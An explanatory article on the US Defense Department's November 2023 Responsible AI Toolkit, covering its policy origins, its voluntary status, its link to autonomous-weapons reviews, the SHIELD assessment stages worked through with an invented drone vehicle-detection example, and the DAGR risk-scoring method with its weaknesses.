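# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023

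## Where the toolkit came from and what authority it has

The Responsible AI Toolkit is a self-assessment guide for artificial intelligence (AI) projects. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the US Defense Department's adoption of AI, wrote it and released it to the public on 14 November 2023. The toolkit combines a questionnaire that covers a project from first idea to daily use, a guide to risk, and a list of more than 70 tools for acting on the answers. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for designing, building, fielding and using AI in line with its ethical principles.

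The CDAO wrote the guide mainly for people on formal acquisition programmes: programme managers, data engineers, model developers, testers, and privacy and cybersecurity staff. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the public website that carries the guide, also addresses "teams of one", where a single person fills every role and builds a tool to meet a need they have noticed. The toolkit covers any project that involves AI. Its definition of AI comes from the 2019 defense authorization act and covers nearly all machine learning.

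### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

On 21 February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles by memorandum. In plain words:

- *Responsible*: people exercise judgment and care, and people remain answerable for how the department develops and uses AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the staff concerned understand how a system works and how its developers built it, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and design records.
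- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for the whole of its life.
- *Governable*: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles apply to office software as well as to weapons. They rest on rules the armed forces already had, including the Constitution, the law of war and existing treaties. They don't include anything an engineer could test, so a team building software to spot vehicles in drone footage can agree that its system should be governable but not know what to measure. The toolkit's answer is to estimate the system's competence, meaning how uncertain it is about a given image and whether the image differs too much from its training data for the output to be useful. This covers only the clause about detecting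 unintended consequences in one of the principles.

The department took more than three years to get from the principles to advice of that kind. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum of 26 May 2021 and set out six tenets, or priority areas, for putting them into practice. *Responsible AI governance* means oversight and accountability structures across the department and within each component (a military service, defense agency or command). *Warfighter trust* covers training, testing, monitoring and user feedback. The *AI product and acquisition lifecycle* tenet covers managing risk from the start of a purchase to the end of a system's life. *Requirements validation* means writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements a system must meet. The last two are a *Responsible AI ecosystem*, meaning cooperation with industry, universities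 and allies, and an *AI workforce* with the necessary skills.

Hicks's memorandum also created a working council, which wrote the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022. In the Pathway, the Department of Defense (2022) divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to a named office. Some are administrative, such as appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component. Others call for resources that project teams could use, such as a library of test metrics and a central store of exemplary AI projects with their failure modes. The CDAO sets guidance and the components carry out much of the work, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

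The toolkit is meant to deliver the Pathway's products to project teams. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls it the "cornerstone" of the Pathway, and the office planned to add the results of other lines of effort as they arrived. CDAO described the first version as a minimum viable product, and most of the tools it listed were open-source software from outside the department.

### The frameworks behind it

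CDAO staff read each principle clause by clause and noted what activity or tool would satisfy each part, which also revealed where no suitable tool existed. They also surveyed assessments and tools already on the market. The CDAO names three main sources in the executive summary but does not itemise what it took from each.

The toolkit's closest predecessor is the Responsible AI Guidelines, published in November 2021 by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the part of the department that brings commercial technology into the military. DIU had begun applying the department's ethical principles for AI to its prototype projects in March 2020. The guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment, which vendors, their military partners and DIU programme managers have to complete. The planning worksheet includes a risk assessment, meant to give everyone on the team the same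 understanding of what could go wrong. Other questions cover potential harms, plans for mitigating errors, the choice of metrics and checks for unintended bias. The toolkit also organises its questions by phase, but covers more of a project's life.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had also piloted the worksheets with 11 vendors in 2022. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that several vendors sent back answers too short to assess. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias, for fear of exposing its algorithm, until DIU made clear that it wanted a description of the metrics, not the source code. Most vendors who reached the deployment phase were slow to share how they would run and monitor their models. DIU considered that an assessment could succeed without resolving every issue, as long as the team had raised and documented the issues. By that standard,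 a long list of recorded risks in a completed toolkit assessment may reflect careful work.

The second named source is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. It is voluntary too, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its clearest link to the toolkit is the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), the toolkit's guide to finding and scoring risks, which the department wrote partly to align its projects with the NIST framework. The CDAO planned to expand DAGR into a defense-specific risk framework in fiscal year 2024, with NIST's help.

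IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives engineers a procedure for identifying the values of the people a system affects and turning those values into requirements they can trace through the design. The early steps of the toolkit's questionnaire, the SHIELD assessment, are much like this procedure. A team identifies its ethical and legal foundations, then converts them into things it can measure. The standard probably influenced these steps more than any other part of the toolkit, though the CDAO does not spell out the connection.

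DIU had complained that vendors faced several competing standards and had no official guidance on which to follow. The toolkit only partly resolves this, because it shows which frameworks the CDAO found useful but does not specify whether complying with one of them is sufficient.

### Two releases in 2023

The toolkit's "release" can mean either of two events. MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet, reported that the CDAO first issued the toolkit as a document in September 2023, for department employees only. The version of 14 November was interactive and open to everyone, with filters for finding the items relevant to a user's role or project. The September audience may have been a little wider than MeriTalk reported, since Margie Palmieri, then the CDAO's deputy chief, said that the office had also shared the toolkit with international partners before the public release, according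 to Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023).

The CDAO said it published the toolkit for transparency. In its announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), the office described a "voluntary process" that it would keep improving, so anyone reading an old assessment should note which version the team used.

### What "voluntary" means for a project

The Department of Defense writes on the toolkit's site that the toolkit "does not, in itself, possess any legal or policy authority". No project has to use it, and completing it does not earn a project any approval. Its gates, which are items a team should address before moving to the next stage, are recommendations, so ignoring one does not in itself break a rule. The tools list does not clear any software for use, and staff who want to install a listed tool still have to go through the normal approval process.

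A contract could make the toolkit binding on a vendor. DIU's worksheets were also guidelines, but a contract could require companies to complete them to DIU's satisfaction, and some firms lost time while their lawyers worked out whether they had that obligation. A project leader who wants a contractor to use the toolkit should put that in the contract and make clear that the contract is the source of the requirement.

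The better reason for using a voluntary process is that compulsory reviews call for much of the same evidence. The CDAO mentions two kinds that many projects will face. Legal reviews examine whether a system and its intended use comply with the law, and authority-to-operate reviews decide whether a system may run on department networks. Using the toolkit gives a team a record of risks, decisions, test results and named owners, which reviewers in both processes are likely to want, though it doesn't replace their own judgment. If a project comes under scrutiny later, the team can also use the record to show what it knew and what it did about it.

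### Weapons reviews under Directive 3000.09

The link is tighter for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, almost ten months before the toolkit's public release. According to the toolkit's site, the directive now requires a project to show that it has planned for consistency with the principles and the Pathway. That is accurate for one stage of review, but the directive's full wording is broader than this summary in one respect and narrower in another.

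| Paragraph | What it covers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.f | AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons generally | Design, development, deployment and use "will be consistent with" the principles and the Pathway |
| 4.1.c(6) | Autonomous weapons that need senior review, before formal development | Three senior officials verify that plans are in place to ensure consistency |
| 4.1.d(6) | The same weapons, before fielding | Three senior officials verify that deployment and use of the AI will be consistent |

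The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The general duty in paragraph 1.2.f covers both kinds, but the senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to some autonomous ones, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship or an occupied base. A targeting aid that leaves the choice of target to a soldier would therefore have to be consistent with the principles, but would not need review by three senior officials. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or logistics models.

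The two reviews also set different tests for consistency. Plans are enough before formal development, but before fielding the officials must verify that deployment and use *will be* consistent, and a plan written years earlier is weak evidence of that. Consistency is one of seven matters they must verify in each review, alongside human judgment over the use of force, testing under realistic conditions and a separate legal review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention paragraph 1.2.f, so its wording leaves the general duty of consistency in place.

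The directive does not mention the toolkit or prescribe a particular form of evidence. A project can satisfy it without using the toolkit, and a completed toolkit does not oblige the officials to approve anything. The toolkit does offer a ready way to produce the plan, and later the test and monitoring records, in a form organised around the principles. The CDAO listed a documentation package for these reviews as still "in development". Consistency with the Pathway is harder to show, because most of the Pathway assigns tasks to offices, such as appointing staff, and it is not obvious how these apply to a weapon. The directive gives one concrete case, requiring components to design AI that is robust against real-world conditions and adversarial attack, "in accordance with" the Pathway. Beyond that, a team's best approach is probably to show that it used the methods the Pathway called for,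 and the toolkit is the main collection of them.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which overlaps with the reliable and governable principles, but it mentions neither the AI Ethical Principles nor the Pathway. Paragraph 1.2.f may therefore already have been changed or removed, so a project leader should check the directive in force before citing it. The department's account of Responsible AI has also changed. Its January 2026 AI strategy, as the GAO summarises it, ties the term to models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, an idea absent from the five principles.

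### The case for speed

The toolkit's designers argue that it speeds up the adoption of AI, although a project leader with no weapons review ahead may reasonably ask whether it will slow the work down. They reason that commanders and operators hold back from a system when they cannot tell where it will fail. Testing and documentation show them where it works and where it does not, so they adopt it sooner and use it for the right jobs. The Pathway made the same argument in 2022, stating that its framework would reduce "uncertainty and hesitancy" and let the department move faster. The recurring phrase is "justified confidence". The confidence must be justified because an operator who trusts a poor system is no better off than one who ignores a good system. MeriTalk reported that Palmieri reduced the subject to three questions: whether the AI does what it should, whether it avoids doing what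 it should not, and whether its users are trained to use it properly.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Defense Innovation Unit observed in its 2022 projects that companies with a solid grasp of Responsible AI also tended to perform better overall. That is suggestive at most, because there were only 11 vendors, the office that ran the process also judged the results, and good engineering firms would probably do well on both counts anyway. The observation is a decent reason to ask bidders about their approach to Responsible AI, but it does not show that filling in worksheets speeds up adoption.

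DIU estimated that each of its three worksheets would take roughly two to six hours, or 6 to 18 hours in total, and longer for a risky project. It called the demand on staff "considerable" even though it had tried to keep the process light. The toolkit covers more than the worksheets do, so a team using all of it would probably need longer. An autonomous weapon bound for senior review would require most of that work in some form anyway. It is less clear whether the full toolkit is worth the effort for a small, low-risk analytics tool, and the CDAO allows teams to use individual parts separately. Either way, DIU advised settling responsibilities, timelines and costs in the statement of work before the project begins, so that vendors can price the work.

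## Working through the assessment, stage by stage

The SHIELD assessment divides an AI project into seven stages and gives the team questions and tasks for each. Its name comes from six kinds of activity, which match the stages only roughly. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the toolkit's background page, defines the activities. A team *sets* foundations by finding the laws, policies, risks and opportunities that matter to the project. It *hones* these into things it can measure, *improves* the system, *evaluates* it, *logs* the results so that others can trace them, and *detects* problems once the system is in service.

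| Stage | SHIELD activity | Main records | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Set | Use case, applicable law and policy, stakeholder map | Whether the project is feasible and has approval to go on |
| 2. Ideation | Hone | Requirements, risk assessment, Statements of Concern, owners | How to respond to each risk |
| 3. Assessment | Hone | Metrics and benchmarks, data card | Whether AI suits the task and the data are good enough |
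| 4. Development or acquisition | Improve | Contract terms, budget, model and system cards | What to build or buy, and on what terms |
| 5. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Evaluate | Test results, revised concerns and risk assessment | Whether the system meets its gates |
| 6. Integration and deployment | Evaluate, Log | Operational test results, training and incident procedures | Whether the system and its users are ready |
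| 7. Use | Detect, Improve, Log | Monitoring results, lessons learned, retirement plan | Whether to keep, retrain, roll back or retire it |

Only intake ends with an explicit decision. In the other stages, the team has to infer from the questions what it is deciding. The Statements of Concern, which are one- or two-sentence records of a risk or opportunity, can also be hard to find. The CDAO's definition of "Set" includes writing them, but the questionnaire puts this task in stage 2, under "Hone".

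### Setting up

A team first chooses whether to work through the full set of items or only the gates, which it can select with a "Gate" switch in the web tool. The CDAO called this short version "LITE" in 2023, and *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) shows a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" button that does much the same thing. The gates are probably enough for a small, low-risk tool. A project with a weapons review ahead should use the full set, because much of the evidence reviewers want comes from the items between the gates. A team that joins a project partway through should also check the earlier stages for anything critical that its predecessors missed.

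The other filters select items by ethical principle, discipline or role. CDAO guidance suggests clearing old filters before applying new ones, and a counter at the bottom of the panel shows how many are active. A forgotten filter can hide questions that the team still has to answer. In a later version, the user starts by choosing a project type, which tailors both the questions and the tools.

Each item also has a RASCI matrix, which shows how involved each role should be. Under the definitions in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), the *responsible* person does the work and the *accountable* person gives final approval. *Supporting* staff help with the work, *consulted* staff contribute before a decision, and *informed* staff receive updates. Matthew Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, lists roles ranging from mission commander to data steward.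 The CDAO intended the matrix to spare programme managers from having to know everything about a programme or chase experts for answers.

The matrix lists job titles, so the team has to add names. On a small team, one person may hold several roles. This works for most items, but someone who is both responsible and accountable for a test will be approving their own work.

### Intake and ideation

An invented project, with invented numbers, can show how the stages connect. A team wants a model that finds vehicles in drone video so that analysts can look at the relevant footage first.

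The intake questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* start with similar past projects and their incidents. The team then lists the laws and policies that apply and explains why they do. CDAO recommends searching for them with Gamechanger, a search engine for defense policy documents, which it moved to the department's GenAI.mil platform in June (CDAO, 2026). Other questions cover the root cause of the problem, the limits of intended use, the degree of human control, and which senior person is accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. The team also maps stakeholders by their interest and influence, and checks whether it can get the data it needs.

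The drone team writes that analysts will use the model over farmland, woodland and desert. Its data check shows that nearly all the available footage comes from farmland and woodland. The team decides to proceed and notes the shortage of desert footage.

During ideation, the team turns users' needs into functional requirements, and those into technical specifications. For example, "find vehicles wherever the unit deploys" becomes "detect vehicles in daylight video over three kinds of terrain", which then becomes a specification for image resolution, processing time and accuracy. The team also assesses the risks, for which the toolkit has a separate scoring guide, and decides whether to avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept each one.

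The results go into the Statements of Concern. CDAO's *Appendix 4. Statements of Concern Worksheet* describes these as the thread that runs through every stage and ties together the assessments, tools and documents. For each concern the CDAO asks for an estimated impact and likelihood, a way to track its priority, and options for mitigation. The team should also start thinking about how it will measure whether the mitigation works. The drone team writes:

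> The model may miss vehicles in terrain absent from its training data.

A concern also needs an owner. The toolkit's responsibility questionnaire covers who tracks progress on concerns, who decides to retrain the model, who can roll it back to an earlier version and who can switch it off. Some of the CDAO's most useful questions are about whether the person in charge of changes has the authority to make them, can see the system's inputs and outputs, and has arranged for someone to take over if they leave. The drone team makes its test lead the owner of the terrain concern and gives the programme manager the power to withdraw the model.

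### Assessment and development

Stage 3 has the same name as the whole questionnaire but is narrower. The team checks that every requirement, concern and mitigation has a method of measurement and a benchmark for success and failure. It also examines how people collected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the place where the system will be used, and whether they are out of date. The team records the answers in a data card, a short standard description of a dataset. The CDAO also asks whether AI achieves anything here that a simpler tool could not. If the team has not sufficiently addressed a concern, the CDAO advises repeating the work of the first two stages.

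The drone team sets its gate at finding at least 95% of vehicles in each kind of terrain. This measures missed vehicles but not false alarms, so a team could meet it by making the model so sensitive that it marks rocks as vehicles. The CDAO asks which type of error matters more for the intended use, so the team adds a limit on false alarms. Its data card also shows that the training set has no desert footage. The team cannot get enough desert footage for training in time, but it can arrange a desert test.

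Stage 4 covers building or buying the system. For a purchase, the CDAO suggests contract terms on documentation, usage rights, data access and audit access to the model. The buyer and vendor should agree who is accountable if the system fails in use, and both should budget for monitoring, retraining, user training and eventual retirement. A traceability matrix links each version of the model to its test results. Robinson and Hanna (2023, *Responsible AI*) had groups at a November 2023 workshop for contractors work through this stage as if bidding for a contract. One group's imaginary system was meant to recognise hostile forces in war zones. Bidding is a good time to work through the stage, since retraining on desert footage will cost the drone team much more if the contract does not already cover it.

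The development questions also cover tools for estimating a model's competence. For object detection, the CDAO suggests uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection, which flags images too unlike the training data. Out-of-distribution detection probably suits the terrain concern better, because a model that misses a vehicle often draws no box around it and so gives no uncertainty score. A check on the whole image can still show that the terrain is unfamiliar.

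Such questions in the questionnaire link to software in CDAO's *RAI Tools List*, which users can also filter. The office presents the entries as illustrations of the kind of tool a team needs, and planned to replace many with its own. It disclaims, in capital letters, any endorsement or approval of the listed tools by the CDAO, the department or the US government. The drone team has to test its out-of-distribution detector as well as get it approved, because a detector that works on street photographs may do badly on drone video.

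### Testing, and a gate the model does not meet

In stage 5 the team tests each component alone and then all of them together, from the sensor to the model. The CDAO asks about performance, safety, and robustness to natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, human error and drift (gradual change in the data or the task). It suggests red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. The team also needs its security approvals before continuing.

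The drone team's model passes in farmland and woodland but fails in the desert, where it finds 412 of 480 vehicles, or 85.8%. The gate requires 95%, which would be 456 vehicles. With a sample this size, chance would typically move the result by about three percentage points either way. The margin is somewhat wider if many of the vehicles appear in the same few videos, but even then luck is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap.

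Because the toolkit is voluntary, an unmet gate does not stop the project. The team has several options:

- *Retrain the model.* The team collects desert footage, trains on it and tests again. The new test needs footage that the model did not see in training.
- *Exclude the desert.* The team narrows the intended use to farmland and woodland, and uses the out-of-distribution detector to warn analysts when a drone flies over anything else.
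- *Add human review.* Suppose the detector flagged the images containing 51 of the 68 missed vehicles. If analysts checked those images and found every vehicle, the total would rise to 463, or 96.5%. If they found only 41, it would be 453, or 94.4%, and still too low. The team would have to test the analysts and the model together before relying on this.
- *Accept the risk.* The senior owner named at intake signs for a model that finds 85.8% of vehicles in the desert.
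- *Change the gate.* This is defensible if the original figure was wrong for the mission, for example because analysts will watch all the footage anyway and the model only sets the order. It is hard to defend if the only new information is the test result.

Excluding the desert from the model's intended use is the quickest sound choice, as long as the unit can do without the model there. The team chooses this option and plans retraining for a later version. It keeps the concern open but adds the desert result to it, changes the statement of intended use and updates the risk assessment.

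### Deployment and use

A model that passes on a test server may fail on field equipment, so stage 6 begins with an operational test on the real hardware. For the drone team, this includes checking that the out-of-distribution warning appears soon enough to be useful. The CDAO then asks how users will learn the system's limits and whether the training worked. The drone team could show analysts desert footage and see whether they stop relying on the model when the warning appears. This stage also covers audits, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and, where appropriate, a way for people the system has harmed to seek redress.

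Stage 7 lasts as long as the system does. The CDAO asks teams to watch for drift, misuse, new uses and loss of skill among operators, and to keep a procedure for switching the system off or rolling it back. The drone team tracks the share of images its detector flags. If this rises from 2% to 15% in a month, the unit is probably flying over new terrain or in a different season, and the team should test the detector again. The plan also needs to state the conditions for retiring the model.

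Going back to the desert could require a new senior review if the model were part of an autonomous weapon that had already passed one. The CDAO notes that Directive 3000.09 requires this when changes to the algorithm, the operating environment or the targets take the weapon substantially outside what officials approved.

Teams should share lessons and near misses through department repositories. In a later version of this stage, the CDAO warns that a report to the incident repository does not automatically satisfy other reporting duties.

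### Where the answers go

According to the CDAO, the web tool as originally designed did not store users' answers. Users could save their work as a JSON file, a structured text format, and reload it later or send it to a colleague. They could also export a PDF for reading. A team that lost its exported file would lose its answers, and the CDAO could not use the tool to count completed assessments or compare their results.

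On a later home page, the CDAO recommends creating an account to save projects and offers shared workspaces for teams. These make joint work easier, but a saved project is not yet a record that an outside auditor can inspect. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna listed a dashboard for overseeing many programmes as "in development", and in 2025 Johnson described a separate portal for sharing tools and documents. Teams should still export a dated copy of their project at the end of every stage and keep it with their other controlled documents.

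### How an assessment goes wrong

A team can answer every question and still learn little about its system. RAI UK (2025), a British research programme, warned that the growing number of AI toolkits could create an industry of "superficial compliance", and found little evidence about how organisations use the toolkits. In a SHIELD assessment, superficial compliance is most likely to show in the thresholds, the Statements of Concern and the records kept after testing.

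Projects set their own thresholds because, as the CDAO sensibly notes, they "have the domain expertise to understand what is appropriate". A single figure for the whole department would not suit every project. A 95% threshold may be stricter than necessary for a model that sorts video for analysts, and far too loose for one that checks whether a road is free of civilian vehicles before a strike.

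But people who are expert in choosing a measure still have an incentive to choose an easy one. Suppose the drone team had set its 95% gate for all terrain combined, and the model had found 1,960 of 2,000 vehicles in farmland and woodland. Adding the desert result gives 2,372 of 2,480, or 95.6%, so the same model would pass. A reviewer should ask for results by operating condition, and check whether the team fixed the threshold before the test and who approved it, preferably someone outside the development team. The CDAO planned to add a tool for accountability over gates and more guidance on benchmarks for common uses, which would give reviewers something to compare a project's figures with.

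A reviewer can easily spot vague concerns by checking whether each one has a measure, a threshold and a named owner. The toolkit's own samples are a poor model, because the CDAO lists possible mitigations for ten concerns but gives a measurement for only one, on privacy. One mitigation reads "Evaluate and mitigate risks in the hardware supply chain", which gives a team no way to tell when it has finished. Others call for the team to "designate individuals" to monitor the system, so there is no owner until someone adds a name. If an owner is named, it is worth asking them when they last looked at the concern.

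Stages 3 to 6 each end with an instruction to update the Statements of Concern, which a team in a hurry can easily skip. Comparing the dated exports shows when this has happened. If the drone team's exports from before and after the desert test are identical, the concern still reads "may miss vehicles" even though the team knows that the model missed 68 of 480. The intended use may also still include the desert, and an analyst who relies on that document would have no reason to doubt the model there.

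## Scoring the risks of a project

During ideation, CDAO asks the team to evaluate each risk, choose a response and evaluate what remains. The office recommends DAGR for this, along with "other risk management frameworks", so a project that already scores its risks another way can probably carry on. A team that follows the Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* takes these steps:

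1. List the risks and sort them into six groups, known as STOPES.
2. Address them in a set order, known as DISARM, starting with the data.
3. Score each risk by its probability and its consequence.
4. Choose to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid each risk, then score it again. The new score is the residual risk.
5. Add up the residual scores in each group, plus a share of the scores of any other AI system that influences this one.
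6. Compare the results with thresholds set by the decision maker.

### Sorting the risks and choosing where to start

STOPES adds operational and sustainability factors to PEST, a business checklist of political, economic, social and technological factors. The examples here are invented for the drone team.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Communities, income, education, employment, public perception | Residents object to the flights |
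| Technological | Systems that are unavailable, compromised or wrong | The model misses vehicles in the desert |
| Operational | Military operations, internal processes, law, ethics, reputation, how people work with the system | Analysts stop checking footage that the model has not flagged |
| Political | Government policy, legislation, international relations | A host country restricts the use of its footage |
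| Economic | Funding, purchasing, labour, market conditions | There is no money for retraining |
| Sustainability | Climate, environment, energy use, human security | Processing the video strains a remote base's power supply |

The toolkit's impact and harm questions can help a team fill the list of risks. CDAO asks about privacy, civil liberties, property and supply chains. It also asks how the system's absence would affect deterrence, so a team can record the risk of not building it.

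The groups overlap, and supply chain risks can fall under several of them. The department puts insecure software under technological factors but a supplier's labour shortage under economic ones. Some social and economic risks could also go under sustainability. Two careful teams could get different group totals from the same list, so it helps to write down the sorting rules and keep to them.

DISARM stands for data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. The Department of Defense puts data first because poor collection, cleaning or labelling causes trouble at every later level. A lack of desert footage, for example, is the cause of the drone team's missed vehicles, though they look like a problem of model operation. Teams have to keep returning to the earlier levels because data that were adequate at launch can go out of date.

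This order can conflict with the scores. A team may have a trivial data risk and a severe risk in model operation, and it would be odd to spend the first month on the trivial one. DISARM is probably most useful for looking for causes before paying for a fix.

### From the first score to the residual risk

Before scoring, the assessors describe what would count as an extreme, major, modest or minor consequence for their project. They then place the event in one of four probability bands: very unlikely (about 0–20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (81–100%). The risk matrix has a number for each combination of consequence and probability.

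In one of DAGR's examples, a social risk is likely and would have an extreme consequence, so it scores 12. A mitigation makes the event very unlikely without making the consequence any milder, and the score falls to 4. Multiplying two ranks from 1 to 4 gives the same results (3 × 4 and 1 × 4). If the rest of the matrix follows that pattern, its cells are:

| Probability | Minor | Modest | Major | Extreme |
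|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Likely | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Unlikely | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Very unlikely | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bands do not specify a time period, so the team has to decide what counts as "the event". The drone model missed 68 of 480 desert vehicles, about 14%, which makes missing any one vehicle "very unlikely". On a flight over five vehicles, however, the chance of missing at least one is about 53% if the misses are independent, which is "likely". If the consequence is major, the same test result scores 3 when the event is missing a given vehicle and 9 when it is missing at least one on the flight.

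Two parts of the Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) would also be useful with DAGR. The guide suggests writing each risk as an "if–then" statement that names the event and its consequence. It also gives sample criteria for each consequence level, such as a cost increase of 10% or more for the highest. DAGR leaves those definitions to the assessors, who should write them before they know which scores would be convenient.

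Each response to a risk affects its score differently. Accepting the risk leaves the score unchanged. Transferring it, for example by making the vendor pay for retraining, may reduce the cost to the team but not the chance of a missed vehicle. The drone team avoids its terrain risk by excluding the desert from the intended use, which might lower the score per flight from 9 to 3. Some risk remains because someone may still use the model there.

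A residual score is a forecast until the team tests the mitigation. Suppose the team had chosen human review instead and wanted to show that a miss was now very unlikely. Fourteen desert test flights in a row without a miss would be fairly good evidence, because if the chance of a miss were 20% per flight, that would happen only about 4% of the time.

### What the example threshold lets through

After rescoring, the team adds up the scores in each group of risks. In DAGR's example, three technological risks score 1, 3 and 3, for a total of 7. The decision maker sets the acceptable levels, and if the project doesn't meet them, the department advises escalating the decision to field the system.

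DAGR gives one worked example of a threshold: every risk scores below 6, the scores in each group add up to less than 30, and there is "zero risk of human and environmental harm". DAGR introduces the last condition with "then", as if low scores guaranteed safety. They don't, so the condition makes sense only as a separate requirement. Taken literally, it would rule out any weapon and most vehicles. A decision maker who adopts it should specify which harms count and how small a chance is close enough to zero.

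The limit on individual scores is weaker than it looks, because an extreme consequence scores 4 and passes whether its probability is 1% or 20%. The condition about harm might catch the 20% risk if people could die, but not if the extreme consequence were a failed mission or a stolen secret. A simple remedy is to require a senior person to sign for every risk with an extreme consequence, whatever its score.

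The limit on sums does not fix this. Seven extreme risks, each with a probability of 20%, have a total score of 28, which is within the limit. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 79%.

Teams can also change the result by splitting or merging risks. Eight technological risks that score 4 each add up to 32, which is over the limit. If the team merges two overlapping risks into one that still scores 4, the sum falls to 28 and the group passes. Splitting can help a project pass the other limit. On the multiplication pattern, an extreme risk with a probability of 28% scores 8 and fails. If the team divides it into two independent causes with a probability of 15% each, each scores 4 and passes, although the combined probability is still 28%. A reviewer should therefore compare the final list of risks with the one from before scoring, and ask about any that the team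 has split or merged.

### When one system depends on another

CDAO asks teams to document at intake how their AI systems will interact, because DAGR scoring requires this information. Suppose a route planner uses the drone model's detections to keep convoys away from hostile vehicles. DAGR calls the drone model the influencing capability and the planner the influenced capability. The team scores each system separately, estimates the strength of the dependency as a percentage, and multiplies the drone model's residual sums by that percentage. The team then adds the results, which DAGR calls derivatives, to the planner's sums.

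In DAGR's example, the strength is 30%, so a social sum of 7 in the influencing system adds 2.1 to the dependent system's social sum. An economic derivative of 0.3 raises the dependent system's economic sum from 4 to 4.3.

If the systems influence each other, the team does the calculation in both directions. DAGR's two-way case has System 1 influencing System 2 at 30%, and System 2 influencing System 1 at 70%. Take residual social sums of 7 for System 1 and 10 for System 2 (the 10 is invented):

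- System 1: 7 + (0.70 × 10) = 14
- System 2: 10 + (0.30 × 7) = 12.1

System 1 had the lower sum on its own but now has the higher one. Both lines use the original sums. If a team updated System 2 first and then used its new sum of 12.1 in the line for System 1, it would get 15.47 for System 1, so it matters that everyone calculates the same way.

DAGR calls for a figure between 0 and 100% but gives no method for estimating it. A figure of 30% could mean that 30% of the planner's inputs come from the detector, or that a detector error has a 30% chance of causing a planner error. These two measures can differ widely, since a planner might take a tenth of its inputs from the detector and still fail whenever those inputs are wrong.

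The chance that an error spreads is closer to what people mean by risk, and a team can measure it. If the team fed the planner faulty detections in 200 test runs and 60 of them produced a dangerous route, the estimate would be 30%, but only for that kind of error. DAGR's example applies the same 30% to all six groups, though there is little reason to think that funding problems or public objections spread between systems at the same rate as technical faults. The department does advise teams to consider whether each derivative should count at all.

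A rough guess at the strength of a dependency can decide the outcome. If the planner's technological sum is 24 and the detector's is 18, the total is 29.4 at a strength of 30% and 31.2 at 40%, and only the first is within the example threshold. Teams should calculate the total with a low and a high estimate and report both. Recording the dependency as a separate risk ("if the detector misses a vehicle, the planner may send a convoy past it") also helps, because derivatives change only the group sums and never the score of an individual risk. The team should then leave that risk out of the derivative to avoid counting it twice.

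### The critique of risk matrices, and the defence

Many of these problems affect risk matrices in general, and the published critique does not address DAGR specifically. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and different users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

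Cox's most serious finding is that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice, when hazards' severity falls as their frequency rises. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, values under 0.5 count as low, and severity and frequency always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is high on one scale, so it rates as medium, but its actual risk (severity times frequency) is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both scales, so it rates as low, but its risk is 0.14. In practice, more severe hazards are often less frequent because people work hardest to prevent the worst events.

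*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example of a four-by-four matrix in which a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 6, while a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4. The plane loses 200 litres a year and the car about 26 (Krisper puts it at 100, which seems to be a slip). Under DAGR's example limit, the car would fail and the plane would pass.

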